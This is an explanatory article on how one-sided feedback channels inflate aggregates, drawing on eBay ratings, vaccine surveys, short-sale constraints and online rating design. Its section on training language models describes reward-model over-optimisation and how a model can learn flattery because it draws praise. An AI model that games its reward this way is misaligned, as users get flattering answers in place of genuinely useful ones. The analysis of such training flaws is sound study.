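# One-sided feedback channels and upward bias in AI evaluation and preference data

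## What a one-sided feedback channel is and how it raises an average

Companies, websites and AI developers often measure quality by averaging the opinions that people choose to record. If satisfied people record their opinions more readily than dissatisfied ones, the average comes out too high. On the auction site eBay, for example, the buyer and seller could each rate the other as positive, neutral or negative after a sale, or post nothing. Dellarocas and Wood (2006), in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, studied 51,062 rare-coin auctions from 2002 and found that 99% of the ratings buyers posted were positive. They estimated that among all buyers, including those who posted nothing, about 79% were satisfied, 20% were mildly dissatisfied and just under 1% were very dissatisfied.

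The estimate uses missing ratings as evidence. Both parties could rate, so a seller's rating gives some information about a sale the buyer didn't rate. Buyers posted no rating in 26% of the sales where the seller's rating was positive, and in about 70% of those where it was negative. Dellarocas and Wood used the frequency and timing of each combination of ratings and silences to estimate the mix of experiences most likely to have produced them. They assume that people who post ratings do so honestly. If some unhappy buyers gave a positive rating to avoid conflict, true satisfaction was probably lower than the estimate.

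A *feedback channel* is any route by which judgments about something reach a published figure or a training signal. The *aggregate* is the single figure that results, such as a star average, a share price, a leaderboard score or an incident count. The *reporting rate* is the share of people holding a given judgment who record it. A channel is *symmetric* if people are as likely to record an unfavourable judgment as a favourable one, and *one-sided* if they are less likely to record an unfavourable one. eBay's channel was one-sided. In Dellarocas and Wood's simplest model, 82% of satisfied buyers posted a rating, against 1.7% of the mildly dissatisfied and 41% of the very dissatisfied. Other channels are one-sided for different reasons, though the arithmetic is much the same. A trader who thinks a share is overpriced may be unable to sell it short (to borrow and sell it, hoping to buy it back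 for less), and a chat window may offer a heart button but no negative equivalent.

### The reporting-rate formula

Suppose that a share q of experiences is good, that people report good experiences at rate a, and that they report bad ones at rate b. Then:

favourable share of reports = qa / (qa + (1 − q)b)

Suppose a product satisfies 60% of its buyers (q = 0.6). Of the satisfied buyers, 10% say so (a = 0.10), while only 2% of the disappointed ones complain (b = 0.02). Out of 1,000 purchases, 600 go well and produce 60 favourable reports, and 400 go badly and produce 8 unfavourable ones, so the published satisfaction rate is 60 out of 68, or 88%. If the complaint rate then falls to 1%, perhaps because the shop has moved its complaints form to a less obvious page, only 4 complaints arrive and the published rate rises to 60 out of 64, or 94%, even though the product is no better.

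For a given q, the reported share depends only on the ratio of the two rates, a/b. The reported odds of a favourable judgment equal the true odds, q/(1 − q), multiplied by this ratio. In the example, the true odds are 1.5 to 1 and the ratio is 5, so the reported odds are 7.5 to 1, or 88% again. If a equals b, the reported share equals q on average, however few people report. On eBay, the praise rate is 82% and the complaint rate is about 4% when the two kinds of dissatisfaction are pooled. The simplest model estimates that 81.5% are satisfied, and with that value the formula gives 99% positive, as expected.

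The inflation also shrinks the differences between products. At a ratio of 5, a product that satisfies 60% of buyers shows 88% and one that satisfies 80% shows 95%, so a gap of twenty points becomes seven. Products with the same ratio stay in the correct order, but those with different ratios can switch places. If dissatisfied buyers complain at a rate of 2% instead of 1%, a product that satisfies 70% of buyers shows 85%, which is below the 88% of the product that satisfies only 60%.

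When the true rate is public, the formula can be solved for the ratio. Zhu, Yin and Zhang (2025), in *Survivors, Complainers, and Borderliners*, compared official results from large AI conferences with what authors posted about their own submissions on Reddit and on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. In one group of comparisons, the conferences accepted about 30% of papers on average, but the acceptance rate among posted papers was 57% on Reddit and 63% on Zhihu. These figures imply that authors whose papers were accepted were about three to four times as likely to post as those whose papers were rejected. At four other conferences, the true rate averaged 21% and the posted rate 63%, which implies a ratio above six.

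### The premises of the argument

The claim that one-sided feedback pushes an aggregate up rests on three premises:

1. Some judgments are unfavourable.
2. People record unfavourable judgments less often than favourable ones.
3. Whoever computes or reads the aggregate does not correct for this.

If all three hold, people will take the thing to be better than it is.

The first premise is seldom disputed, but it limits how much the channel can inflate the result. If 99% of customers are happy, the channel can overstate that share by at most one percentage point. Whether the second premise holds is an empirical question, and the answer varies by channel. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018) supports it for a customer chat service. The study trained a model to infer ratings from chat sessions, applied it to sessions that customers had left unrated, and concluded that most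 of those customers had probably been dissatisfied. But the premise can fail or even reverse, and it may have reversed at the four online retailers studied in *Understanding and Overcoming Biases in Customer Reviews* (Askalidis and Malthouse, 2016). There, customers who reviewed unprompted gave ratings up to half a star lower than customers who reviewed in response to an email.

The third premise matters because a reader who knows the ratio can undo the bias by multiplying the reported odds by b/a, which turns 88% back into 60%. Even rough knowledge may be enough for some purposes. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) built a model of eBay buyers that allows for biased ratings and calibrated it to the company's records. In the model, the chance of correctly identifying a seller's type was above 95% after 25 transactions. This result doesn't come from observing real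 buyers, but it shows that a biased figure can still be informative.

Reports alone don't reveal the ratio, because finding it also requires counting the cases nobody reported. eBay at the time published no figure for transactions without feedback, though Dellarocas and Wood argued that it should. Correcting the mix of good and bad outcomes doesn't always remove the bias either. Zhu and his co-authors reweighted the posts to match the true acceptance rates, and the average review score was still too high because the rejected authors who posted had unusually high scores. At ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, the average score they reported fell between the 80th and the 99th percentile of all rejected papers. These authors had a grievance, and a near miss gives an author more to complain about than a clear rejection does.

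### Systematic bias, random noise and plain counts

Random noise falls on either side of the truth, so its effect on an average shrinks as reports accumulate. The error from a one-sided channel is systematic. It always has the same sign, and more data does not reduce it. With 68 reports, the 88% in the example has a margin of error of about 8 points. With 68,000 reports, the margin shrinks to a quarter of a point, which makes 88% look precise even though the true figure is 60%.

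Surveys of COVID-19 vaccination allow this bias to be measured. Vaccination is a fact rather than a judgment, but the same arithmetic applies, with "vaccinated" in place of "satisfied". *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official counts. The largest, which recruited respondents through Facebook, gathered about 250,000 responses a week and by mid-May 2021 overstated uptake by 17 percentage points. A carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people was off by 4 points at the same date, and its margin of error contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds. For estimating the national rate in April, the Facebook survey was less accurate than a random sample of ten people would have been. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found a similar pattern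 in India, where a survey with a median of 25,000 responses missed the official figure by 37 points on average and one with 2,700 responses missed it by 14.

Bradley and colleagues use an exact formula for such errors:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here N is the size of the population, n is the number of people who respond, σ is the standard deviation of the quantity in the population, and ρ is the correlation between a person's answer and whether the survey records it. In a symmetric channel ρ is close to zero. Even a small ρ can cause a large error. In the shop example, a ρ of 0.16 produces the whole error of 28 points. The square root depends on the fraction of people who respond, not on their number, so a bigger shop with the same reporting rates gets the same error.

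A *positive-only reaction*, such as a heart, can express approval but not disapproval, so the complaint rate is zero and the favourable share is 100% whatever the quality. The number of hearts still carries some information, but it doubles when the audience doubles. Dividing hearts by views corrects for this by including people who saw the item and did not react. Counts of complaints or accidents understate the number of bad experiences even when the channel is symmetric. If people report 2% of 400 bad experiences, the register holds 8 entries. If it holds 4 the next year, either the number of bad experiences or the reporting rate could have halved.

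### Level bias and drift

If q, a and b stay fixed, every further thousand purchases adds 60 favourable reports and 8 unfavourable ones, so the figure stays at 88%. This constant gap between the aggregate and the true value is *level bias*. The three premises alone do not establish *drift*, which is a gap that grows over time.

The reporting rates might keep shifting. If the complaint rate falls from 2% to 1% and then to 0.5%, the published share rises from 88% to 94% to 97%, and each step looks like an improvement. Selection might also increase, for example if a developer tests more versions of a product each year and publishes only the best score. Or somebody might change the product to raise the aggregate figure rather than to please the people whose feedback it summarises.

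A gap can widen without the channel getting worse. The Facebook survey's error grew from a few points in January 2021 to 17 in May, and Bradley and colleagues attribute most of the growth to a rising ρ. *Big data, big problems* (2021), the survey designers' reply, argues that a rising ρ does not have to mean a growing sampling bias, and notes that Bradley and colleagues had said so themselves. Suppose vaccinated people were twice as likely to respond throughout. By the reporting-rate formula, the error would be 4.5 points when 5% of adults had received a dose and 17 points when half of them had. The factor of two is invented for illustration, but it comes close to the observed pattern with only the vaccination rate changing.

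### How feedback trains and ranks language models

AI developers routinely optimise their models against an aggregate of human judgments. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert (2025) describes in three steps in a book of the same name. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect *preference data*, usually by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. They use this data to train a *reward model*, a second model that scores any answer by predicting human approval. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

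In the usual reward model, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, so adding ten points to every score leaves that probability unchanged. A channel that inflated approval of all answers equally would therefore do little harm in training. A channel does harm when some feature of an answer, such as flattery, raises the chance of recorded praise or lowers the chance of a recorded complaint, because the model can then learn to produce that feature.

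Companies also collect feedback from ordinary users, often as a thumbs up or thumbs down on a single answer. Satisfied and dissatisfied users can report at different rates, as they did on eBay. There is less room for this difference when users choose between two answers, because each vote for one is also a vote against the other.

Training can produce drift even when the channel is symmetric. The reward model only approximates what people want, and strong optimisation exploits the errors in that approximation. Lambert calls the result over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while real quality levels off and then falls. In one experiment he describes, researchers at Anthropic split a set of preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a language model against the first. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model stopped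 carrying over to the second. Developers commonly limit over-optimisation by penalising the language model for moving far from its starting point. A one-sided channel makes the problem worse by pushing the error towards whatever people praise and seldom complain about.

Developers and the public also use aggregates to compare finished models. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and a *leaderboard* is a public table that ranks models by score. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), one of the best-known leaderboards, users see two anonymous answers and vote on which is better, and the votes determine each model's *Arena score*. Each vote combines praise for one answer with criticism of the other, so if such a leaderboard is one-sided, the cause must be something other than the voting format, such as developers choosing which scores to make public.

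## Short-sale constraints: when pessimists cannot trade

A share price combines many investors' judgments of what a company is worth. Investors who think the price is too low can buy shares, while those who think it is too high can sell only if they already own some. A pessimist who owns none has to borrow a share and sell it short. This lets them influence the price, much as a prediction market lets a sceptic bet against a research claim.

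A *short-sale constraint* is any ban, cost or practical obstacle that hinders short selling. In a chapter of Fabozzi's *Short Selling* (2004), the economist Owen Lamont describes a share-lending market with no central exchange. A short seller has to find an owner willing to lend, and the owner can demand the share back at any time. *Asset Prices Under Short-Sale Constraints* (Bai, Chang and Wang, 2006) cites research in which about 70% of mutual funds said their own rules forbade short selling. Short sellers are also unpopular, and in 1995 Malaysia's finance ministry proposed caning them as a punishment.

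### Miller's argument

The economist Edward Miller argued in 1977 that constraints like these make shares too expensive, and he restated the argument in two chapters of Fabozzi's book. He assumes that investors disagree about what a share is worth, but their estimates can be unbiased, with an average equal to the true value.

He then assumes that pessimists who own no shares cannot sell any. An investor who thinks a $100 share is worth $90 and one who thinks it is worth $20 both make no trade.

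The argument also requires that a minority of investors can hold all of a company's shares. If a company has issued 10 million shares and each buyer takes 1,000, 10,000 buyers are enough. The price settles at whatever the ten-thousandth most optimistic investor will pay, and that investor is usually much more optimistic than average. Miller compares this to the art market, where nobody expects a painting's price to reflect what the average person would pay for it. The premise looks realistic for most shares. He cites a study by Chen, Hong and Stein in which the average US stock was held by only 1.29% of mutual funds, and by about 7% even among the largest fifth of companies.

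Miller also assumes that investors stick to their own valuations, even though they could work out that some people who disagree with them cannot trade. The main objection to Miller concerns this assumption.

### An example with ten investors

Suppose ten investors value a share at $82, $86, $90 and so on up to $118, for an average of $100. The company has issued two shares, and each investor may hold one. If nobody can sell short, the shares go to the two investors who value them most, at $114 and $118. The price must be low enough for both of them to buy and high enough that the next investor, who values a share at $110, does not. It therefore lies between $110 and $114, although eight of the ten investors think a share is worth $110 or less.

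Now each investor can also short one share. A short seller borrows a share and sells it, so every short sale adds one to the number of shares that buyers must hold. At a price between $94 and $98, six investors want to own a share and four want to short one. The two original shares and the four borrowed ones are just enough for the six buyers. The price is slightly below the average valuation because investors must still be willing to hold the two shares that the company issued.

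If the spread of opinion doubles, valuations run from $64 to $136 in steps of $8 and still average $100. The price rises to between $120 and $128 without shorting, but falls slightly, to between $88 and $96, with it. Wider disagreement therefore raises the price only when pessimists cannot short.

Miller's result also depends on there being enough optimists to buy all the shares. If the company had issued eight shares instead of two, eight of the ten investors would have to own one, and the original price without shorting would be between $86 and $90. Doubling the disagreement would then lower the price.

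In this example, the price without shorting also reflects an investor's good news but not the same investor's bad news. Suppose the investor who valued the share at $106 discovers an accounting problem and now thinks the share is worth $60. Without shorting, the price doesn't move, because this investor did not own the share before and does not own it now. With shorting, the price drops to between $90 and $94. If the same investor had instead found good news and raised their valuation to $130, the price would have risen even without shorting, to between $114 and $118.

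Overpricing of this kind is a level bias. It lasts as long as the disagreement and the constraints do, but it doesn't tend to grow unless one of them grows. It should shrink as a company builds a record and opinions converge. Miller uses this to explain why newly listed shares tend to do badly over their first years. The buyers are the people who most overestimated the company, and they lose money as the price falls. Researchers who test the theory therefore look for shares with unusually poor later returns.

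### Paying more than anyone thinks a share is worth

In Miller's model, the price never exceeds the most optimistic valuation. Harrison and Kreps (1978) showed in *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations* that it can, because an investor may pay more than a share is worth to them if they expect to sell it later to someone who will overvalue it.

Lamont gives an example in Fabozzi's book with two groups of investors and a stock index. Both groups believe the index is equally likely to end up at 3,000 or 1,000, so both think it is worth 2,000 today. They disagree only about a piece of news due halfway through, which Group A thinks will reveal the final value and Group B thinks will reveal nothing. Each group knows what the other believes, and each is rich enough to buy the whole index.

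If the news is good, A will value the index at 3,000 and B still at 2,000. With no short selling, A sets the price at 3,000. If the news is bad, A's valuation drops to 1,000, B's stays at 2,000, and B buys everything at 2,000. Both groups think the two outcomes are equally likely, so both expect an average price of 2,500 after the news and will pay 2,500 today. The extra 500 is the value of being able to resell to whichever group turns out to be more optimistic.

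In a survey, all these investors would say that the index was overvalued and unlikely to fall soon. The model predicts heavy trading whenever one group replaces the other as the more optimistic. Short selling would break the pattern, because after good news B could sell borrowed shares to A at 3,000 and push the price down.

Lamont doubts that such investors are fully rational. Since Robert Aumann in 1976, economists have argued that, under some conditions, rational people who know each other's opinions cannot keep disagreeing, because each would treat the other's opinion as evidence. Overconfidence is one reason real investors might keep disagreeing.

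### Traders who discount for missing bad news

In *Constraints on Short-Selling and Asset Price Adjustment to Private Information*, Diamond and Verrecchia (1987) object that short-sale constraints are widely known. They compare a constrained market to a referendum in which people may vote yes or abstain but cannot vote no. The result favours the yes side if the motion passes whenever yes votes outnumber no votes, but the bias can disappear if the organisers require a fixed number of yes votes. They argue that traders who know about the constraint similarly adjust how they interpret the market.

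In their model, a share is worth either 1 or 0, with equal probability. Some traders know which. The others have no private information and trade because they need cash or have savings to invest. A dealer, called a market maker, quotes prices to all of them without knowing who is informed. Competition forces the market maker to set each price at the share's expected value, given all the trading so far and the order that has just arrived.

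At each moment, at most one trader arrives. An informed trader who has bad news, owns no share and is not allowed to short does nothing. The market maker sees only that no trade took place, which could also mean that nobody wanted to trade. But moments without a trade are more common when the news is bad, so a rational market maker lowers the price a little after each one.

In this example with invented numbers, the share is worth either $100 or $0. A trader arrives half the time. Half of all traders are informed, half already own the share, and nobody may sell short. The table shows what the market maker would see in 160 moments when the news is good and 160 when it is bad.

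| What the market maker sees | Good news | Bad news | Expected value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A purchase | 60 | 20 | $75 |
| A sale | 10 | 30 | $25 |
| No trade | 90 | 110 | $45 |

The share's expected value at the start is $50. The values in the last column, weighted by how often each row occurs, also average exactly $50, so the price is unbiased even though nobody can short. The correction comes entirely from the bottom row. If the market maker ignored quiet moments and left the price at $50 after each one, the average would be about $53. If everyone could short freely, quiet moments would be equally common in both cases, and ignoring them would not bias the price.

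The constraint still slows the price's response to bad news. When the news is bad, one round of trading lowers the average price from $50 to $45, whereas with free shorting it would fall to $43.75. Diamond and Verrecchia find that a ban also slows the response to good news, but by less. They also find that the price of the last trade is too high after a quiet spell, even when every trader is rational. The market maker's quotes fall during the spell but the last trade price doesn't change, so anyone who takes it as the share's current value will overestimate that value.

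A constraint that raises the cost of shorting without forbidding it mostly drives out people who were selling for reasons other than bad news. This can make the remaining short sales more informative. In principle, that could speed up the market's response to bad news, though Diamond and Verrecchia consider it unlikely.

### Why a constraint might lower the price

Bai and colleagues accept that rational traders allow for the missing bad news, and ask what happens if those traders dislike risk. In their model, only some investors have private information, and they trade partly on that information and partly to offset risks they carry elsewhere. Someone whose income depends on the oil industry, for example, might short an oil company as insurance.

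Blocking the insurance trades removes sellers and raises the price, much as Miller would predict. Blocking the informed trades makes the price less informative. Uninformed investors still estimate the share's value correctly on average, but they are less sure of it, so they will hold it only at a discount. In the model, an uninformed investor holds one share when the price equals the expected payoff minus the variance the investor perceives in that payoff. If the expected payoff is 100 and the variance is 5, the price must be 95. If a constraint hides enough information to raise the variance to 8, the price must fall to 92. When this effect outweighs the loss of sellers, the constraint lowers the share's price.

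*Informed Trading with a Short-Sale Prohibition* (Lenkey, 2015) also presents a model in which a ban can raise or lower the average price. The price tends to be higher when the ban stops informed traders from selling. Lenkey objects to Bai and colleagues' assumption that all informed investors receive one identical shock to their holdings and all uninformed investors another. In Lenkey's model, the two groups differ only in what they know.

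### The premise on which the models part

In all these models, some pessimists cannot sell, but the models differ in what the remaining traders infer from that. In Miller's account, and in Harrison and Kreps's, an investor who knows that others think less of a share does not lower their own valuation. In Diamond and Verrecchia's, every trader treats the absence of sales as evidence. Whether the reader of an aggregate corrects for a one-sided channel is the same question, except that these traders have money at stake.

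The answer depends partly on why people disagree. Others can learn from a pessimist's silence if the pessimist knows something, but not if he merely has a gloomier temperament. The answer also depends on what traders know about the channel. To discount correctly, Diamond and Verrecchia's market maker must know how many traders are informed, how many already own the share and how many face each kind of constraint. To correct eBay ratings, a reader would need to know the equivalent facts about buyers who leave no feedback.

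*Differences of Opinion and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns* (Diether, Malloy and Scherbina, 2001) describes a plausible way for the correction to fail. An informed investor might stay out of the market because the share is overpriced and they cannot short it, or because the price looks about right. If other traders assume the investor thinks the price is about right, they leave their own valuations unchanged. The price is then too high even though no one is stubborn or overconfident.

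### A mispricing that anyone could calculate

Overpricing is hard to prove because nobody usually knows the true value of a share. In one case in March 2000, proving it took little more than multiplication. 3Com, a maker of network equipment, owned Palm, which made handheld organisers. 3Com sold about 5% of Palm to the public and planned to give the rest to its own shareholders later that year, at about 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share.

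Palm closed its first day at about $95. At that price, each 3Com share came with roughly $145 worth of Palm, yet 3Com closed at $81.81. These prices implied that the rest of 3Com, a profitable business with more than $1 billion in cash and no debt, was worth minus $63 a share, or minus $22 billion in total. Newspapers pointed this out the next day, according to Chicago Booth's *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, but the discrepancy lasted for months.

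Lamont and Thaler (2003) attribute Palm's high price relative to 3Com's to short-sale constraints. The obvious trade was to buy 3Com and short Palm, but so few Palm shares were in public hands that borrowing one was expensive or impossible. They argue that this kept informed traders from pushing Palm's price down. The constraint does not explain why anyone bought Palm when 3Com offered the same shares for less, which they attribute to irrational or badly informed buyers.

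*A Solution to the Palm–3Com Spinoff Puzzles* (Cherkes, Jones and Spatt, 2024) argues that the prices made sense. Owners of publicly traded Palm shares could lend them to short sellers, at fees that reached 60% a year, but 3Com could not lend the shares it held. A traded Palm share therefore earned income that a Palm share inside 3Com did not. In the paper's example, if the distribution is a year away and lending earns 28% of the share price over that year, $28 of a $100 Palm share's price reflects lending income and $72 reflects the value of Palm itself. There was also a risk that the distribution would never happen. In 30% of 84 comparable cases that other researchers collected, the prices failed to converge, sometimes because the parent company cancelled its plan.

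Someone has to end up holding each share without lending it out, and Cherkes and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation leaves open why that person would pay for lending income without receiving any. They suggest that such holders may have doubted that the distribution would go ahead. Under either account, lending fees were high because Palm shares were so hard to borrow, so the constraint raised the quoted price. Even if every buyer was rational, multiplying Palm's market price by the number of Palm shares would have overstated what the company was worth.

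### Do shares that are hard to short do worse later?

To see whether Palm was an exception, Lamont and Charles Jones studied a period when the cost of shorting was public. From 1926 to 1933, the New York Stock Exchange ran a central market for borrowing certain shares, and the *Wall Street Journal* printed a daily list of the borrowing rates. A share joined the list when demand from short sellers exceeded the ordinary supply. Lamont reports in Fabozzi's book that new entrants then earned 1 to 2 percentage points a month less than other shares of similar size, or 12 to 24 points over the year. The ratio of their market price to their accounting value peaked at 30% above normal just before they joined the list and was 5% above normal three quarters later.

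Shorting these shares was profitable even after borrowing fees. The fees were published in the newspaper, so this is hard to reconcile with a market full of traders who correctly discount for missing bad news. But the sample is extreme, because the list covered only about 90 shares in an average month, and Lamont describes them as the ones that everyone wanted to short.

Companies sometimes create the constraint themselves. Lamont collected 270 cases from a 25-year period in which a firm threatened, sued or publicly accused its short sellers, or took technical steps to make its shares harder to borrow. One of these firms was Solv-Ex, which claimed to have a cheap way of extracting oil from tar sands. In February 1996, after short sellers called it a fraud, the company urged shareholders to take delivery of their share certificates, which would have removed the shares from the lending market.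 The price rose from about $25 to $35 within three weeks. By July 1997 it was $4.25, and in 2000 a court ruled that Solv-Ex had defrauded its investors. Across the sample, returns in the following year were about 2 percentage points a month below normal. Part of this shortfall may arise because fighting short sellers is itself a warning sign, since managers with something to hide have more reason to do it. Lamont replies that a warning sign should move the price at once, whereas these shares kept falling for years.

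### Do shares that people disagree about do worse later?

Diether and colleagues tested the other half of Miller's argument on a much larger set of companies. They measured disagreement by the spread of analysts' earnings forecasts for a company, divided by the average forecast. Every month from 1983 to 2000, they sorted US shares into five groups by the previous month's disagreement, held each group for a month and compared the returns. If Miller is right, shares with more disagreement should do worse. If traders discount properly, as in Diamond and Verrecchia's model, disagreement should make no difference. If disagreement is a sign of risk, shares with more of it should do better, because investors demand higher returns for bearing risk.

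The 20% of shares with the most disagreement returned 9.48 percentage points a year less than the 20% with the least. The gap was widest among small companies and those whose shares had recently done badly. About two thirds of it came from high-disagreement shares doing worse than shares with middling disagreement, as Miller's theory predicts.

Diether and colleagues used forecasts that had not been adjusted for share splits, because the adjustment could hide disagreement. The standard database adjusted old forecasts for later splits and rounded them to the nearest cent. If a share had since split ten for one, forecasts of 10 and 14 cents both became 1 cent. Shares split after they have risen, so the companies whose forecasts appeared to agree would have included many whose shares later rose.

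They also argued that any friction that keeps negative opinions from coming out, not just a limit on short selling, should raise prices in the same way, provided that traders are not perfectly rational and nobody can easily profit from the error. Their example is the analysts, who have reasons to keep quiet when they have a poor opinion of a company, so the published forecasts lean towards optimism before any investor has traded on them.

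Researchers still dispute whether disagreement caused the low returns. Johnson (2004), in *Forecast Dispersion and the Cross Section of Expected Returns*, explains the same pattern without short-sale constraints. Shares in an indebted company resemble an option on its assets, because shareholders keep the gains above the debt while lenders absorb some of the losses. Option theory implies that more uncertainty about the assets lowers the expected return on such shares. Veenman and Verwijmeren (2020), in *Earnings Surprises, Mispricing, and the Dispersion Anomaly*, found that the poor returns were concentrated around earnings announcements. They attribute these returns to differences in how likely companies are to meet analysts' forecasts, which investors fail to account for, and they rule out disagreement and short-sale constraints as the cause.

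Some researchers find the opposite, that returns rise with disagreement. Doukas, Kim and Pantzalis (2006) found this using a measure of disagreement meant to exclude other influences, and *Price of Analyst Disagreement* (2026) lists nine papers from 1985 to 2014 that report a positive relationship. Chen, Hong and Stein found that shares mutual funds were abandoning did about 6 percentage points worse over the next year than shares funds were taking up. Others count this result in Miller's favour, but he was unsure about it. He wrote in Fabozzi's book that he would have expected the reverse, and suspected that funds take several months to build up or sell off a large holding.

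### Disagreement and constraint together

Much of this conflict may arise because the tests measured one condition at a time, while Miller's theory requires both disagreement and limits on shorting. In the ten-investor example, a ban on shorting would change nothing if everyone valued the share at $100, and disagreement would not matter much if pessimists could short freely. Boehme, Danielsen and Sorescu (2006), in *Short-Sale Constraints, Differences of Opinion, and Overvaluation*, therefore examined the two conditions together. They found significant overvaluation among shares that met both conditions, and no systematic overvaluation when either condition was missing.

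Few shares seem to meet both conditions. Matthew Driskill re-examined returns around earnings announcements and concluded that the well-known link between forecast spread and low returns comes from uncertainty rather than disagreement. With a cleaner measure of disagreement, higher disagreement went with higher returns across the whole sample. Only 3.5% of the firms were likely to be short-sale-constrained. Among these, Driskill found a robust effect of the kind Miller predicted, although the results for disagreement and constraint combined depended on how disagreement was measured.

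Such a small figure is hard to reconcile with Miller's view that optimists set the price of nearly every share. He relied on short selling being rare, and in 1993 short sellers had sold only 0.82% of the shares of the median company on the two largest US exchanges. But low short interest does not show that pessimists were unable to trade. Lamont notes that shares in large companies are usually cheap and easy to borrow, so few investors may have wanted to short most of them. Short interest can also be low because shares are hard to borrow, and it is zero when nobody can borrow them. The evidence for overpricing is strongest where researchers observed the constraint directly, through lending fees or a company's campaign against its critics.

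### The 2008 ban on short selling

If short-sale constraints raise prices, suddenly imposing one should make prices jump. In September 2008, during the financial crisis, the US Securities and Exchange Commission temporarily banned most short sales in nearly 1,000 financial stocks. *Shackling Short Sellers* (Boehmer, Jones and Zhang, 2013) found that short selling in the larger companies fell by about 77%, but that the ban appeared to have no effect on share prices.

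In an earlier version by Boehmer and colleagues (2010), the banned stocks rose sharply compared with similar stocks still open to short sellers, which could easily have led one to conclude otherwise. However, the government announced its bank rescue programme on the same day, and it was aimed at many of the same companies. The stocks that regulators added to the list later, when there was no such coincidence, did not rise. The cost and quality of trading did worsen. The gap between buying and selling prices widened, individual trades moved prices more, and prices swung more within the day.

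Diamond and Verrecchia's model fits these results well, since it predicts a less informative market with no upward bias. The results are evidence against a simple reading of Miller, in which any ban should inflate prices. They are weaker evidence against his mechanism, because a ban removes only existing short selling. If short sellers account for 2% or 3% of a company's shares, stopping them barely changes the number of shares that buyers must hold, so the price should barely move. Palm was at the other extreme, with a tiny public supply, intense disagreement and lending fees that reflected high demand to short the stock.

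## Online ratings: why criticism goes missing and scores creep up

Published ratings lean heavily towards praise, even though most ratings sites let a disappointed customer post one star for free. Customers are freer in this respect than investors, who may be unable to act on their opinion that a share is overpriced. Some platforms have no button for disapproval. On others, people hold back because they fear retaliation or feel guilty about harming someone. Many dissatisfied customers go elsewhere without rating anything. These causes leave different traces in the data, which affects whether they can be corrected for.

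### Buttons that only express approval

Facebook launched its Like button in 2009 with no dislike button. In 2016 it added five more reactions, including sadness and anger, but still no dislike. Someone who thinks a post is bad can comment or scroll past, but neither lowers the number of likes. An angry reaction isn't a reliable substitute for a dislike, because under a news story it may be aimed at the event rather than the article.

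YouTube has like and dislike buttons, but in November 2021 it stopped showing viewers the number of dislikes, so the public count now includes only positive votes. Suppose two repair tutorials have 1,000 likes each, one with 20 dislikes and the other with 3,000. Before the change, viewers could see that 98% of the votes on the first were favourable, compared with 25% on the second. Now they see 1,000 likes on both. Creators can still see the dislikes on their own videos, and YouTube still uses dislikes to adjust its recommendations.

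YouTube said it hid dislike counts to protect creators from harassment, particularly from groups that organised "dislike attacks" on videos. It had run a trial earlier that year, and reported that viewers who couldn't see the count were less likely to join in and that small channels had suffered most. If so, the old count sometimes biased ratings downwards, because it included votes from people who didn't care about the video's quality. But hiding the count also hid genuine criticism, and Jawed Karim, one of YouTube's founders, objected that viewers were losing a quick way to spot bad videos.

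An app can also require users to give feedback. Shahout, Peisakhovsky and colleagues (2023) studied one such app, the music service Piki, in *Interface Design to Mitigate Inflation in Recommender Systems*. Piki's listeners must choose dislike, like or super-like before they can hear the next song.

### Retaliation on eBay

eBay originally published each rating immediately, so whichever party rated first risked an angry reply. In the coin auctions that Dellarocas and Wood studied, 129 buyers rated first and gave a negative rating. Sellers answered with a negative rating of their own in 31 of these cases, or 24%. When the buyer opened with a positive rating, sellers gave a negative one in 12 cases out of 14,640.

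Some of the angry replies may have been deserved, since a sale that goes wrong can leave both parties unhappy. Dellarocas and Wood therefore accounted for each party's own experience when they estimated how a rating from the other party changes their behaviour. They measured the change in the chance that someone who hasn't yet posted will do so at any given moment. For a very dissatisfied seller, a negative rating from the buyer multiplied that chance by about five, while a positive one cut it to about a quarter.

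Buyers behaved as though they feared a negative rating in return. A very dissatisfied buyer became about 2.5 times as likely to post a negative rating once the seller had posted a positive one. The seller could rate only once and so could no longer retaliate. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 4.0, but the increase is hard to explain if buyers had nothing to fear. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012) argue in *Engineering Trust* that this kind of reciprocity distorts reputations and hampers trade, and they used laboratory experiments to study how changing the flow of feedback could manage it.

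eBay made two changes. In 2007 it added anonymous ratings that only buyers could give and that sellers saw only as averages. In 2008 it stopped sellers from giving buyers negative or neutral ratings at all. Garg and Johari (2019), in *Designing Informative Rating Systems*, call the 2007 arrangement "one-sided feedback", meaning that only one of the two parties rates. Such a channel can still be symmetric, provided that buyers are as ready to complain as to praise.

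The 2008 change made the seller's channel completely one-sided. Sellers can now only praise a buyer or stay silent, so a buyer's ratings are little help in judging whether that buyer pays on time. But Klein, Lambertz and Stahl found that buyers' ratings of sellers became more informative after the change and that buyers became more satisfied.

The scores still stayed very high. Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, found that the median eBay seller had 100% positive ratings and that even a seller at the tenth percentile had 98.21%. Retaliatory ratings can't explain this, because sellers could no longer give them.

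### Customers who leave without rating

Many disappointed customers don't think a rating is worth the trouble. In Dellarocas and Wood's simplest model, very dissatisfied buyers posted far more often than mildly dissatisfied ones, although both faced the same risk of a hostile reply. One plausible reason is that an item slightly worse than its photograph annoys buyers but gives them little reason to write about it.

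Airbnb provides more direct evidence. Andrey Fradkin and colleagues studied the effect of offering a coupon to guests who had not yet reviewed their stay. More guests left reviews, and more of the reviews were negative, which suggests that guests with bad experiences had been less likely to review unprompted. Airbnb had also tried to prevent retaliation by revealing the guest's and host's reviews together. Fradkin and colleagues reported that this reduced the share of five-star ratings by only 1.2%.

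### A labour market where scores rose for nine years

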